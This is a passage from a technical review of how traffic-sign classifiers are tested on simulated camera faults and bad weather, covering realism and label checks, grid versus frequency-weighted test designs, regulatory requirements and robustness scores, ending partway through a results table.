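Another approach starts with how the camera can fail. In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers go through a device part by part and list how each part can fail and what effects each failure has. Atif et al. took 13 camera failures from such an analysis and turned each into an operation on traffic sign images, with 103 versions of these operations in total.

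| What the software does to the image | Failures it imitates | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Lays another picture over it | Dirt, broken lens, rain, ice, banding, condensation | 66 |
| Changes the values of its pixels | Noise, wrong brightness, black pixels, missing colour filter | 24 |
| Blurs or resamples it | Wrong focus, uncorrected colour fringes, missing demosaicing | 13 |

This list is useful because each defect has a cause in a known part of the camera. A sensor measures only brightness and needs a mosaic of tiny red, green and blue filters to record colour, so Atif et al. imitate a missing filter by converting the image to greyscale. Demosaicing then computes full colours from the mosaic. A real demosaicing failure would affect the sensor's raw data, but the benchmark photographs are already finished, so the software has to imitate the failure's effect by processing and resizing them.

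Cropping also makes lens defects harder to simulate realistically. Dirt on a lens lies in front of the whole frame, and a sign 50 pixels wide takes up less than 4 percent of the width of a GTSRB video frame, so a single speck could hide the sign completely or miss it. When the software lays a picture of a dirty lens over the crop, it shrinks the whole lens's dirt pattern to fit on one sign. Colour fringes are also strongest towards the edges of the full frame, not of the crop. Real dirt stays in one place on the lens while the sign moves past it, so a sign hidden in one frame may be clearly visible in the next.

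Recent papers describe individual faults in more detail. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) models each grain of dust as a soft dark spot with a random shape and depth. The number of grains is chosen to darken the picture noticeably, so it doesn't indicate how dusty real lenses get. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) includes raindrops on the lens, overexposure, a camera knocked askew by a bumpy road and a plastic bag over the lens. It uses a search algorithm to find faults that lead a simulated driving system into danger.

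Faults can also interact. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of faults in cameras, radar and laser scanners with software to simulate them, puts interacting faults in a separate category. One example is a cracked lens that lets in moisture, so that the crack and the condensation together scatter and bend light in complex ways. Overlaying pictures of a crack and condensation on a photograph doesn't reproduce this, because the blending formula can cover or tint a pixel but can't move light from one place to another. Water drops raise the same problem because they act as small lenses. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026), a benchmark for crowd-counting programs, therefore gives its simulated drops settings for refraction and blur as well as brightness.

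### Editing by generative models

Generative models, which are neural networks that produce images, can also learn from examples what bad weather looks like. Many current ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. An editing model redraws the scene in a photograph to follow an instruction such as "make it snow". In 2019, Jöckel and Kläs decided against an earlier type of generative network because its results seemed too unstable.

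The results have since become much better. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) compares generative models with conventional filter libraries at adding fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 clear-day photographs from car cameras. A jury of AI models that can interpret images accepted pictures from the best generative model as realistic about 3.6 times as often as those from the best filter library. The jury also rejected some genuine photographs of bad weather. For most conditions, it accepted pictures from the leading generative models at least as often as genuine ones, presumably because it was judging how typical a picture looked and real fog often looks untypical.

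The defects a generative model adds depend on its training examples. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model to add snow and rain to small traffic sign images, arguing that handwritten filters cannot capture the variety of real weather. Their examples came from CURE-TSR, a collection of sign images with 12 kinds of defect, each applied at five set severities. The snow and rain in that collection are simulated, so the model learned to imitate simulated weather.

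Learning from real weather is harder because nobody can film the same drive in sunshine and in snow with every car in the same place. *RealWeather* (2026) instead starts from real videos of bad weather, generates clear versions of them, and uses these pairs to train a model that can add or remove bad weather.

The main drawback of generative editing is that the model may redraw things it should leave alone. An overlay is guaranteed to leave a pixel unchanged wherever its opacity is 0, but an editing model offers no such guarantee. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) shows several failures in aerial photographs. In one, the model changed the position and colour of cars when it should have changed only the weather, and in another it failed to change the weather.

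A small change of this kind can alter a traffic sign's meaning. *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation* (2026) describes a model that paints new signs into street scenes, mainly to produce training data for rare classes. The model sometimes added small lettering under the number, because its training data included nonstandard real signs with such lettering. It squashed three-digit numbers on signs seen at a sharp angle and occasionally dropped a digit. Shadow or dirt on the original sign could give the new one the wrong colour. The researchers caught bad samples with text recognition software, but a tester who uses such a filter will also lose some signs that are correct but hard to read, which are the ones a test needs.

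A generative model also gives the tester less control over severity, because an instruction such as "heavy rain" doesn't specify a measurable amount, so some developers combine it with conventional computer graphics. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) first works out the shapes and lighting in a driving video, changes the weather with explicit parameters, and then uses a diffusion model to make the result look natural. It still has difficulty with spray from other vehicles and with heavy fog, which should hide distant objects without erasing them. Sielemann and colleagues used a generative model only for the worn and dirty surfaces of their artificial signs and a graphics program for the rest.

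### Checks on realism

The simplest check is to look at the pictures. Jöckel and Kläs report that their pictures looked authentic in a preliminary evaluation, and they list a comparison with natural defects as future work. People immediately spot steam that glows at night, but they are worse at noticing that the noise in a dark picture has the wrong texture, and this error may strongly affect a neural network's output.

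Comparing measurements of simulated and real images is a less subjective way to judge realism. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) uses a generative method to add fog, rain, snow and darkness to street scenes from Cityscapes. It then compares the results statistically with real photographs from ACDC, a collection that shows places in both normal and bad conditions. In most kinds of weather, its images were closer to the real ones than those of earlier artificial benchmarks.

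Hasan and Peng used photographs of real weather to set the severity of their simulated rain and snow. They took photographs labelled as rainy or snowy from an existing collection of crowd scenes and looked for simple measurements that distinguish them from clear ones. They chose contrast and colour saturation for rain, and brightness and saturation for snow. They then adjusted each of their three severity levels until its values fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real photographs.

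This check can expose rain that is far too strong or too colourful. It can't confirm that the streaks look right, since a picture merely faded to the right contrast and saturation would also pass. Hasan and Peng describe the benchmark as a controlled stress test, and say that the check covers selected aspects of appearance and does not establish whether their model rankings would hold for natural weather. They didn't test combinations such as darkness with motion blur.

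### Checks on the label

A realistic image can still have the wrong label. Researchers who generate test images distinguish validity from label preservation, as defined in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024). An image is valid if people can recognise it as something the classifier is meant to handle. It preserves its label if it also still shows the original class. If an editing model turns a speed limit of 80 into a clean 60, the image is valid but its label is now wrong, and the test counts the correct answer "60" as an error. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes the same problem with images that mix two pictures, where a model loses points for recognising something that is in the image.

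Programs can filter out some invalid images automatically, but *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) treats human judgement as the more precise standard and measures the automatic filters against it. The results of human checks depend heavily on which images people see. In the evaluation of *DILLEMA* (2025), a system that edits test images with generative models, human judges found that only one of 300 edited images no longer matched its label. When they looked at 100 images that a classifier had got wrong, they considered only 82.7 percent valid. Invalid images make up a larger share of the errors because a classifier is more likely to fail on them. If 17.3 percent of the errors in a test came from invalid images, removing those errors would lower a reported error rate of 10 percent to a little over 8 percent. Testers should therefore check the images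 that the classifier got wrong as well as a random sample.

Sometimes the tester can correct the label after adding a defect. Seven of the 23 defects in Hasan and Peng's benchmark hide people or move them out of the picture, so the correct count changes. Their software subtracts those people, which typically lowers the count by about 9 percent but can lower it by up to 80 percent. A traffic sign has only one label, so if dirt covers the digits on a speed limit sign, the tester can only discard the image or make "unreadable" a permitted answer.

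Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) tested people to decide when a picture has become unreadable, in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. About 2,000 participants saw photographs for a fifth of a second each and said whether each one showed a car. The researchers had altered the photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur and noise, over the full range of severity. They measured the visible change on a scale from 0 (the picture looks no worse than the original) to 1 (all the visual information is gone). The limit for each defect is the point at which people start to do significantly worse than on the originals. Up to that limit, Hu and colleagues require a classifier to be as accurate as on unaltered pictures.

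The limits differ widely between defects. People tolerated blur up to 0.98 and frost up to 0.84, but random colour changes only up to 0.48. The standard filters of Hendrycks and Dietterich changed brightness more than people could tolerate, which makes the test unfair. Their noise, blur and frost stayed below the limits, so they left out pictures that people can still recognise.

A scale of visible change also addresses a problem with fixed settings. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, point out that the same increase in brightness makes objects harder to see in a bright photograph but easier to see in a dark one. They therefore choose settings at random, measure the visible change in each picture, and group the pictures by that measurement. With 14 defects and 7,718 participants, they found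 a larger gap in robustness between people and neural networks than earlier tests had shown.

Neither study supplies limits that a tester could adopt unchanged for traffic signs. The scale measures the change from the base image, so a sign that was already blurred can become unreadable after a small further change. The limits also depend on resolution. The limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, which is about the size of many GTSRB images. Telling an 80 from a 60 also takes finer detail than recognising a car. Hu and colleagues say that their data apply only to the task, the kind of image and the defect they come from, so a tester would have to repeat the experiment with traffic signs, preferably setting separate limits for speed-limit signs and for signs that people can recognise by their shape.

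## Choosing the conditions and how often each occurs

A tester who can simulate rain, dirt and darkness at any severity must decide which combinations to use and how many images to make of each. One design, the severity grid, applies every defect at the same few strengths to every base image and shows which defects and strengths make a classifier fail. The other, the sampled design, starts from situation settings, each of which is a complete set of circumstances covering the place, time, weather, and state of the sign and the camera. The tester samples each setting in proportion to how often it is expected to occur in use, and can then estimate a failure rate.

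### The same errors, averaged in two ways

The best-known robustness tests, such as the one by Hendrycks and Dietterich, are grids that test each condition at several fixed levels of severity. For traffic signs, *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019) presents examples from CURE-TSD, a dataset that shows the same road scene at several levels of rain, shadow or noise. Because only the condition changes, a tester can increase the rain level by level and see at which level the classifier starts to misread the sign. This requires no weather statistics, and the result does not depend on how often it rains where the classifier will be used.

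The error rate in use is Σ p(s) · e(s), where p(s) is how often severity s occurs and e(s) is the classifier's error rate at that severity. An average over a grid of severities counts each one equally, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier fails in use.

Suppose a classifier misreads 0.5 percent of signs in a good view, 4 percent in light rain, 8 percent in steady rain and 20 percent in heavy rain through a dirty lens. The table weights these error rates first equally and then by the share of driving done in each condition. Both the rates and the shares are invented.

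| Condition | Error rate | Share of grid | Adds to average | Share of driving | Adds to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good view | 0.5% | 25% | 0.13 | 80% | 0.40 |
| Light rain | 4% | 25% | 1.00 | 12% | 0.48 |
| Steady rain | 8% | 25% | 2.00 | 7% | 0.56 |
| Heavy rain, dirty lens | 20% | 25% | 5.00 | 1% | 0.20 |
| Overall | | | 8.1% | | 1.6% |

The grid average is about five times the failure rate, although both come from the same four measurements. Which errors to reduce first also depends on which figure is used. Halving the errors in heavy rain would cut the grid average from 8.1 to 5.6 percent, but the failure rate only from 1.64 to 1.54 percent. Halving the errors in steady rain instead would cut the failure rate to 1.36 percent.

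The failure rate hides how mistakes cluster. An average of 1.6 percent does not show that a car with a dirty lens misreads one sign in five for as long as heavy rain lasts. Testers should therefore also report the error rate in each condition.

A sampled test also contains few of the worst images. Out of 10,000 images drawn by frequency, only about 100 would show heavy rain through a dirty lens, compared with 2,500 in the grid. A tester can avoid this by testing all conditions in equal numbers and weighting the errors by frequency afterwards. Each error in heavy rain then has a weight of 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04 and each error in a good view a weight of 0.80 / 0.25 = 3.2, and the result is again 1.64 percent.

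This works only if every cell of the grid corresponds to a real condition that has a frequency, and nobody can look up how often "level 3" fog occurs. The number of combinations is also an obstacle, since nine defects, each absent or present at one of three strengths, can combine in 4⁹ = 262,144 ways. Many grids therefore vary one defect at a time and omit combinations such as a dirty lens on a wet night.

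Choosing conditions at random doesn't by itself make them representative. Sielemann and colleagues drew the conditions for their artificial sign images from distributions they chose themselves. They placed a tree in three quarters of the scenes to cast shadows, picked lighting evenly from 327 recorded environments and made 500 images of every sign class. In half of the images with vertical poles, they added more signs to the pole to make the task harder. These choices are reasonable for a varied dataset, but the average error on it is no closer to a real failure rate than an average over a grid of conditions. The dataset includes each image's imaging settings, so a tester who knew the real frequencies of the conditions could at least reweight part of the results.

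One project can use both designs for different purposes. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) tests a program that estimates how likely a classifier is to be wrong about a given picture. The pictures show an urban environment in Germany, simulated in the driving simulator CARLA. For the training data, the researchers varied the weather uniformly to include plenty of bad weather. For calibration and evaluation, they drew the weather at random from ten years of real observations, because an error probability is only right for a particular mix of conditions.

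### Drawing the situation before the defects

Jöckel and Kläs designed their 2019 framework for the sampled approach. It lists many defects of the object, the context and the sensor. For traffic signs, these include graffiti, snow on the sign, heat shimmer and compression errors.

The developer then works out what makes each defect more or less likely. For traffic signs, the main factors are location, time, weather, light and the car's speed. The framework arranges these in a graph with arrows from each factor to whatever it influences, and the arrows never form a loop. For example, time influences weather and traffic, and location determines the type of road.

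Each arrow needs a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given another. An example is the probability that the temperature exceeds 30 degrees at a certain place at 3 p.m. on the 143rd day of the year. In simplified form, the probability of a complete situation is then

p(time, place, weather, defects) = p(time) · p(place | time) · p(weather | time, place) · p(defects | time, place, weather)

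The software can draw a situation in the same order. It uses statistics on when people drive to pick a time, such as 6 p.m. in November, then picks a place that has traffic at that hour, and then weather that fits both. The time, place and weather determine the defects and their severity.

This order rules out impossible images, such as one with low sun at midnight, and gets the frequency of combinations right. Suppose heavy rain falls during 2 percent of driving and 25 percent of driving is in the dark. Software that draws the two independently will put both into 0.5 percent of the images. If half of the heavy rain falls after dark, the correct share is 1 percent, so the independent draw includes one of the hardest conditions half as often as it should.

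If the base photographs already show a defect at a representative rate, the tester can leave it out of the simulation so that it doesn't count twice.

The software stores the setting with each image as metadata. It can also add readings that the car's other sensors might have given, such as a GPS position with a typical error of about 8 metres. Testers can then calculate the error rate for each condition, or reweight the results for a rainier country without altering any new images. A car has a rain sensor but nothing that directly measures how badly a picture is degraded, so developers can also use the simulated readings to build a program that warns when the classifier is unreliable.

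Jöckel and Kläs also planned a reverse mode, which they had not built by 2019. The tester would choose the defects, such as darkness with a steamed-up lens, and the software would find realistic settings in which they occur together. This would provide many examples of a rare combination while keeping the surrounding circumstances plausible.

### From 1,307 signs to 2.7 million settings

Groß and colleagues used this framework in 2023 to build data for a study of uncertainty estimates. They assumed a roadworthy passenger car driving in Germany at different times. They randomly divided the 1,307 series in GTSRB's training set into 522 for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing, which leaves one series unaccounted for.

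The study simulated nine defects: rain, darkness, haze, natural and artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, steam on the lens and motion blur. The training images follow a grid, with each defect at low, medium and high intensity. Nine defects at three intensities, plus the original, would make 28 versions of each image, or 438,480 images in all. The study reports 409,440, so some versions must be missing.

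For the calibration and test images, Groß and colleagues sampled from 2.7 million situation settings, which they generated from the historical records of Deutscher Wetterdienst, Germany's weather service, and street locations in OpenStreetMap, a public map. They altered each image series 28 times, each time with a different setting drawn at random. This produced 10,976 altered series and 329,280 images in each set. Together the two sets used 21,952 draws, less than 1 percent of the available settings.

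Each series keeps one setting throughout, except that motion blur and artificial backlight may change, as they can on the road when a car brakes or another car's headlights come into view. Keeping the setting constant matters because Groß and colleagues combine the classifier's outputs over a series by majority vote. If the classifier misclassifies a sign in 20 percent of images, each image has its own weather, and the errors are independent, at least two of three images will be wrong only 10.4 percent of the time, so voting will look effective. But if a film of dirt causes the error, all three images are likely to be wrong together, and voting helps much less.

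Keeping dirt on the lens constant may make its effect too uniform, since a real sign moves past the specks as the car approaches.

Groß and colleagues also shortened each calibration and test series to ten consecutive images from a random starting point, to avoid a bias from the distance to the sign. Otherwise, every series would start with a distant sign and end with a near one, and a program could treat the effect of distance as the effect of having seen more images. The shortening makes images from the middle of the approach appear more often. A series of 30 images has 21 possible starting points, and only one of them includes the first image, while ten include any given image from the middle.

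### Guessed frequencies and missing conditions

Groß and colleagues describe the resulting calibration and test data as representative of the intended conditions of use. Their classifier misclassified 8.3 percent of the altered test images. How close this is to the failure rate on German roads depends partly on the settings.

The weather service measures rain, but there seems to be no national record of dirty signs or steamed-up camera lenses, so the framework relies on expert estimates for these. The effect of a wrong estimate is easy to calculate. If the worst condition in the table makes up 2 percent of driving instead of 1 percent, and the good view makes up 1 percentage point less, the failure rate rises by 0.01 · (20 − 0.5), or about 0.2 percentage points. If the worst condition makes up 10 percent, the failure rate doubles to 3.4 percent. A tester who isn't sure of a frequency can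 repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible values and report the range.

Even measured weather needs interpretation. An hourly total of 5 millimetres may mean an hour of steady rain, or a ten-minute cloudburst at 30 millimetres per hour followed by dry weather. These look different in camera images. Weather services also record around the clock, whereas most people drive by day, so a tester who draws hours evenly from the records will get night-time settings about half the time. Similarly, a map shows where streets are but not how many cars use them, so a tester who draws locations evenly will give a farm track as much weight as a busy motorway.

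The graph of influences can also lack an arrow, such as one from weather to driving speed. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that, on real driving data from more than 60 countries, its system missed 0.52 percent of signs in clear weather, 0.34 percent in moderate rain and 0.27 percent in heavy snow. One possible reason is that people drive more slowly in bad weather. The researchers give a similar explanation for their results in towns, where lower speeds keep each sign in view for more frames. A simulation that adds snow without slowing the car would miss this effect.

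Tests on benchmark photographs also lose the connection between a sign and its surroundings. Signs with a limit of 120 stand beside fast roads, where motion blur tends to be strong, while stop signs stand at junctions, where cars slow down. GTSRB doesn't record where each sign stood, and Groß and colleagues drew the settings at random, so their data can place a stop sign on a motorway. If blur makes the small digits on speed limit signs especially hard to recognize, random pairing will understate the error.

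Some conditions are missing because the software can't draw them. Groß and colleagues simulate nine defects, but not snow, stickers, faded colours or branches in front of the sign, all of which occur in Germany. A setting from a snowy January evening would therefore produce a dark picture with a clean sign. Suppose that snow or branches partly cover 2 percent of signs and that the classifier misreads 30 percent of those. The failure rate in the table would rise from 1.64 to 0.98 · 1.64 + 0.02 · 30 = 2.2 percent, but a test without snow or branches would not show this increase.

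In some other applications, the operator can control the conditions. Berghoff and colleagues mention biometric checks at borders, where operators can largely standardise the surroundings and bring them close to those in the training data. A carmaker can't do this with roads, but can exclude snow from the intended conditions of use. The car must then detect when it has left those conditions. Groß and colleagues describe such a check, which could compare the car's GPS position with the region the classifier is meant for. They left it out of their study because they had chosen only data from within the intended conditions.

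### What standards and law require of test data

Testing for the insufficiencies that ISO 21448 covers needs both designs, because a grid can help find the conditions that trigger a failure and a sample can help estimate how often those conditions occur.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, deals with data more directly. ISO published the first edition in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which it can issue faster than a full standard. According to ISO, the document describes a framework for the whole life of an AI system, including data quality and completeness, verification and validation methods, and the evidence for an assurance argument, which is a reasoned case that the system is safe.

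BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies part of the framework to an object detector, up to the assurance argument. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, by Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), applies ISO/PAS 8800 to datasets, from collection and labelling to maintenance, and uses safety analyses to find hazards caused by gaps in the data. For a test on altered images, an assurance argument would have to justify the list of defects and the frequency of each one, including the guessed frequencies.

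The EU Artificial Intelligence Act has the most explicit rule. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, test data for high-risk AI systems must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete, in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties and take account of the geographical and other characteristics of the setting where the system will operate. Providers must also manage the assumptions behind their data and identify relevant gaps. The article gives no numerical threshold and doesn't mention simulated defects, but it allows providers to meet the requirements with a combination of datasets, so they could use a sampled set alongside a grid.

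Whether a test set is representative depends on the classifier's intended purpose, which the provider sets. The definition of intended purpose reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider states in the instructions and other documents. Under this definition, a test set without snow could be representative for a classifier that the provider doesn't offer for use in snow.

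For type-approved cars, however, Article 10 does not apply directly. The Act divides EU product laws into two lists, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* shows the two main regulations on motor vehicle approval in Section B. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reworded the rule for that section. Under the new wording, only the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing and the final articles of the Act generally apply to high-risk systems in Section B products.

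The requirements can still apply to cars through vehicle law. Under one of the Act's final articles, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account in future delegated acts (detailed rules) on AI safety components under the main regulation on vehicle approval. According to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, corresponding requirements are expected to be added to the vehicle laws and other Section B legislation "in due course", but it gives no date. The Commission also revises vehicle rules separately, as it did for fully automated vehicles in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

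High-risk obligations for AI in products covered by Annex I generally take effect on 2 August 2028, but that date doesn't bring Article 10 into force for type-approved cars because only a limited list of articles applies under Section B. Industry guidance can give a different impression. For example, *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, from the intelligent transport association ERTICO, gives the same date for high-risk obligations on vehicle safety components.

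A sign classifier used outside a car may fall under different rules. The Act separately lists AI safety components in the management and operation of road traffic as high-risk, and Article 10 applies directly to them from 2 December 2027. A roadside system that reads signs as part of such a safety function would therefore need representative test data under the Act itself, even if a car used the same classifier.

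## Scoring a classifier on simulated defects, with and without training on them

Applying fifteen defects at five severities to each of GTSRB's 12,630 test images produces 947,250 altered images, each of which the classifier labels correctly or incorrectly. To compare two classifiers, a tester has to summarise these results in a few figures, and the choice of figures can change which classifier scores better. The training data affect the comparison at least as much. A classifier trained on simulated rain usually does better on simulated rain, but not necessarily on anything else.

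### One set of answers, several scores

The most detailed score is accuracy by severity, 1 − E(c, s), where E(c, s) is the share of images with defect c at severity s that the classifier misclassifies.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a single figure for ImageNet-C, their collection of altered ImageNet photographs. Some defects are harder than others, since fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. To adjust for this, they divide a classifier's errors by those of a reference, AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

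CE(c) = Σ E(c, s) / Σ E_ref(c, s)

Both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over all 15 defects. AlexNet has an mCE of 100 percent by definition, and lower is better.

A classifier can achieve a low mCE by making few mistakes on any kind of image. The relative mCE therefore measures only the additional errors that the defects cause. It uses the same formula, but subtracts the error rate on base images from every E(c, s), for both the classifier and the reference.

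*Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures* (Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler measure, the accuracy drop, which is the difference between accuracy on the original images and on the altered ones. For a defect with several versions, the paper reports the smallest and largest drops. A tester concerned with safety may also want to know the worst condition, the one with the highest E(c, s) in the grid.

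The table applies these scores to two invented classifiers, using two defects at three severities.

| | Reference | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on base images | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Error in rain, severities 1, 2, 3 | 20, 40, 60% | 6, 12, 30% | 6, 10, 14% |
| Error in darkness, severities 1, 2, 3 | 12, 18, 30% | 2, 4, 6% | 7, 8, 9% |
| Mean error on altered images | 30% | 10% | 9% |
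| Mean corruption error | 100% | 30% | 32.5% |
| Relative mean corruption error | 100% | 40% | 30% |
| Mean accuracy drop | 20 points | 9 points | 5 points |
| Error in the worst condition | 60% | 30% | 14% |

Classifier A is better on base images and has the lower mCE, but classifier B is better on every other summary score. A's mCE is the average of 48/120 for rain and 12/60 for darkness, and B's is the average of 30/120 and 24/60. Because the reference classifier makes half as many errors in darkness as in rain, misreading a dark image raises the mCE twice as much as misreading a rainy one. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any reference classifier can be used, even one that is always wrong. With that reference, however, the mCE equals the mean error, and B has the lower score.

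The accuracy drop has a different weakness. A classifier that guesses at random is equally accurate with and without simulated rain, so its drop is zero. The drop is therefore only useful alongside the accuracy on base images.

Such reversals also occur with real networks. Of two standard designs, ResNet-50 has a lower error rate than DenseNet-121 on unaltered ImageNet photographs (23.9 percent against 25.6), but DenseNet-121 has the lower mCE (73.4 percent against 76.7). ResNet-50 also has a relative mCE of 105 percent, which means that the defects reduced its accuracy slightly more than they reduced that of AlexNet, a much weaker network. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that networks from AlexNet to ResNet had become more accurate in general but barely more robust. This finding matters to researchers who want to know why networks fail, but a carmaker presumably cares more about how many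 signs the classifier misreads in the rain than about how well it reads them in dry weather.

Some papers use the same name for a different score. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) describes its mean corruption error as an average of error rates over the conditions, with no reference classifier. By that definition, classifier A would have an mCE of 10 percent instead of 30.

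A classifier used on video should also give steady answers. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure this with the flip probability, the chance that the answer changes from one frame to the next although the picture has hardly changed. When they gradually changed the scale of photographs, much as a sign grows in view when a car approaches it, the small network ResNet-18 changed its answer in 15.6 percent of pairs of adjacent frames. Steadiness and accuracy don't always improve together. Adding batch normalisation, a common training technique, to the network VGG-19 made it more accurate on altered photographs but less steady.

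### Classifiers that trained on clear photographs

*CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) tested sign classifiers on defects missing from their training data. The dataset has 2,206,106 images of 14 types of sign, some from Belgian street videos and the rest from scenes built in Unreal Engine 4, a program for making computer games. The researchers used video effects software to add 12 defects at five levels.

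The researchers assigned each video sequence entirely to either training or testing. They trained seven classifiers on 7,292 clear, real images and tested them on 3,334 images for each combination of defect and level, or 200,040 in total. One classifier was a small neural network. The others applied simpler statistical methods to the brightness, colours or edges in the images.

The most damaging defect was codec error, a video compression fault that moves parts of the picture to the wrong place. It lowered accuracy by at least 30 percent at level 1 and at least 46 percent at level 5. Blur and overexposure lowered it by at least 27 percent at their most severe. Darkening lowered accuracy by only a few percent, because the software evened out the brightness of every picture before classifying it.

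A higher severity level didn't always make an image harder to classify. Each level of lens dirt added patches somewhere in the full video frame, and these often didn't cover the sign. In rain, most classifiers lost more accuracy between no rain and level 1 than at any later step, because even level 1 filled the scene with drops. A curve of accuracy against severity therefore also depends on how the developers spaced the levels.

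Finding a sign can be much harder than classifying a cropped one. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) tested detectors on full scenes from the related CURE-TSD collection. Darkening, noise and blur each reduced performance by 30 to 48 percent, dirty lenses by more than 50 percent, and overexposure by more than 80 percent. The two studies used different programs and measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a classifier that works well on dark images is of little use if the detector misses the sign.

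Berghoff and colleagues used a stricter score in their 2021 case study on GTSRB. They tried many variations of each test image and counted the image as a success only if the classifier classified all of them correctly. A robustness score of 86.5 percent for rotations of up to 15 degrees would mean that 13.5 percent of the images failed at one angle or more. The error rate across all rotated images could still be as low as 0.4 percent if each of those images failed at just one of 31 angles.

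A network pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on GTSRB classified 99.0 percent of the unaltered test images correctly. A smaller network trained only on GTSRB classified 97.4 percent correctly. Both had robustness scores of at least 93.9 percent for random noise, rotation and simple changes of brightness and hue. But when every pixel could change slightly and independently of the others, the smaller network passed on only about half of the images. The pre-trained network failed on almost all of them, despite its higher accuracy on unaltered images.

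Both networks scored lower when the brightness change varied across the picture, as it does when part of a sign is in the shade, and they scored very low on pictures with added stickers. Both had trained on rotated and slightly recoloured pictures but not on pictures with stickers, and Berghoff and colleagues think such differences explain at least some of the pattern.

They also tested pairs of changes. The robustness score was 94.7 percent for shifting the picture, 93.0 percent for rescaling it and 85.5 percent for doing both. At most 5.3 + 7.0 = 12.3 percent of the images failed under either change alone, but 14.5 percent failed under the combination. At least 2.2 percent of the images therefore failed only when both changes were combined, and testing one defect at a time would have missed them.

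Atif and colleagues trained three standard networks on clear images of German, Belgian and Italian traffic signs and tested them on all 103 versions of the 13 camera failures. On the German set (GTSRB), banding (lines across the picture) lowered accuracy by 3.1 to 4.7 percentage points. Noise, ice, a broken lens and extreme brightness lowered it more.

The next test combined the scores for three images of the same sign, a method called a sliding window. On GTSRB, this removed all errors for six of the 13 failures, including blur, dirt and condensation. Noise, ice, broken lenses and extreme brightness remained difficult, presumably because they can spoil all three images at once.

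These results make the classifiers look somewhat better than they are. For each failure, Atif and colleagues report the network that did best on it, so no single network achieved all the published figures. They also merged the signs into eight or nine broad categories, such as blue circular signs, so confusing two signs in the same category doesn't count as an error. The three Belgian images of each sign come from different cameras at the same moment, so they don't show how well a classifier would do with images from one camera as the car approaches.

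### Adding the defects to the training data

In a further experiment, Temel and colleagues added altered images to their training data. They chose 20 large, clear images of each sign type and added 11 altered versions of each, one per defect, for a total of 3,080 images. Average accuracy on the altered test images fell by 0.45 percent. When they instead added the same number of altered images from the game software, accuracy rose in 72 of the 84 combinations of classifier and defect, mostly by between 1 and 4 percent.

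Both sets of added images showed simulated defects, so the defects alone can't explain the difference. The altered real images were copies of photographs that were already in the training data. The images from the game software included 220 different pictures of each sign type, with new angles and lighting. Temel and colleagues attribute the improvement to this variety.

The same group also added mirrored and upside-down signs, which lowered accuracy by 6.78 percent. Mirroring a "no parking" sign flips its diagonal line, and the classifiers started to confuse the mirrored sign with "no stopping", which has two crossed lines.

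Atif et al., largely the same team that tested the camera failures in 2022, got a much larger benefit in 2023 when they added all 103 altered versions of every training image to the training data. On GTSRB, the best classifier trained on clear images misread 82 of 12,570 clear test images, while the best one trained with the failures misread none. On the Italian images, errors fell from 46 to 9 out of 1,159. Accuracy on altered images was close to 100 percent for most failures, but some versions of ice reduced it to 89.4 percent on the Italian signs.

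They also trained one network on a single failure at a time. Adding only dirty images raised its lowest accuracy on dirty Italian signs from 74 to 96 percent. For 12 of the 13 failures, adding images with that same failure helped most. The exception was condensation, for which images with a broken lens helped most.

The classifiers that trained on failures had two advantages in this comparison. First, they had about a hundred times as many training images as the others, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. Second, they trained on the same defect patterns that appeared in the test. Atif et al. laid each of 36 pictures of dirt and 15 of broken lenses over both the training and the test signs, so only the signs themselves were new in the test. A network could do well by learning to ignore those 36 dirt patterns, which will differ from the dirt on a real lens.

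In their January 2026 comparison, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained a small network on 19,610 clear images from CURE-TSR, usually with an altered copy of each image. They made the copies in different ways and tested the network on images with snow and rain. The table shows its accuracy at level 5, the highest test level. Any generated weather in the training images was also at level 5.

| Altered copies in the training data | Snow, level 5 | Rain, level 5 |
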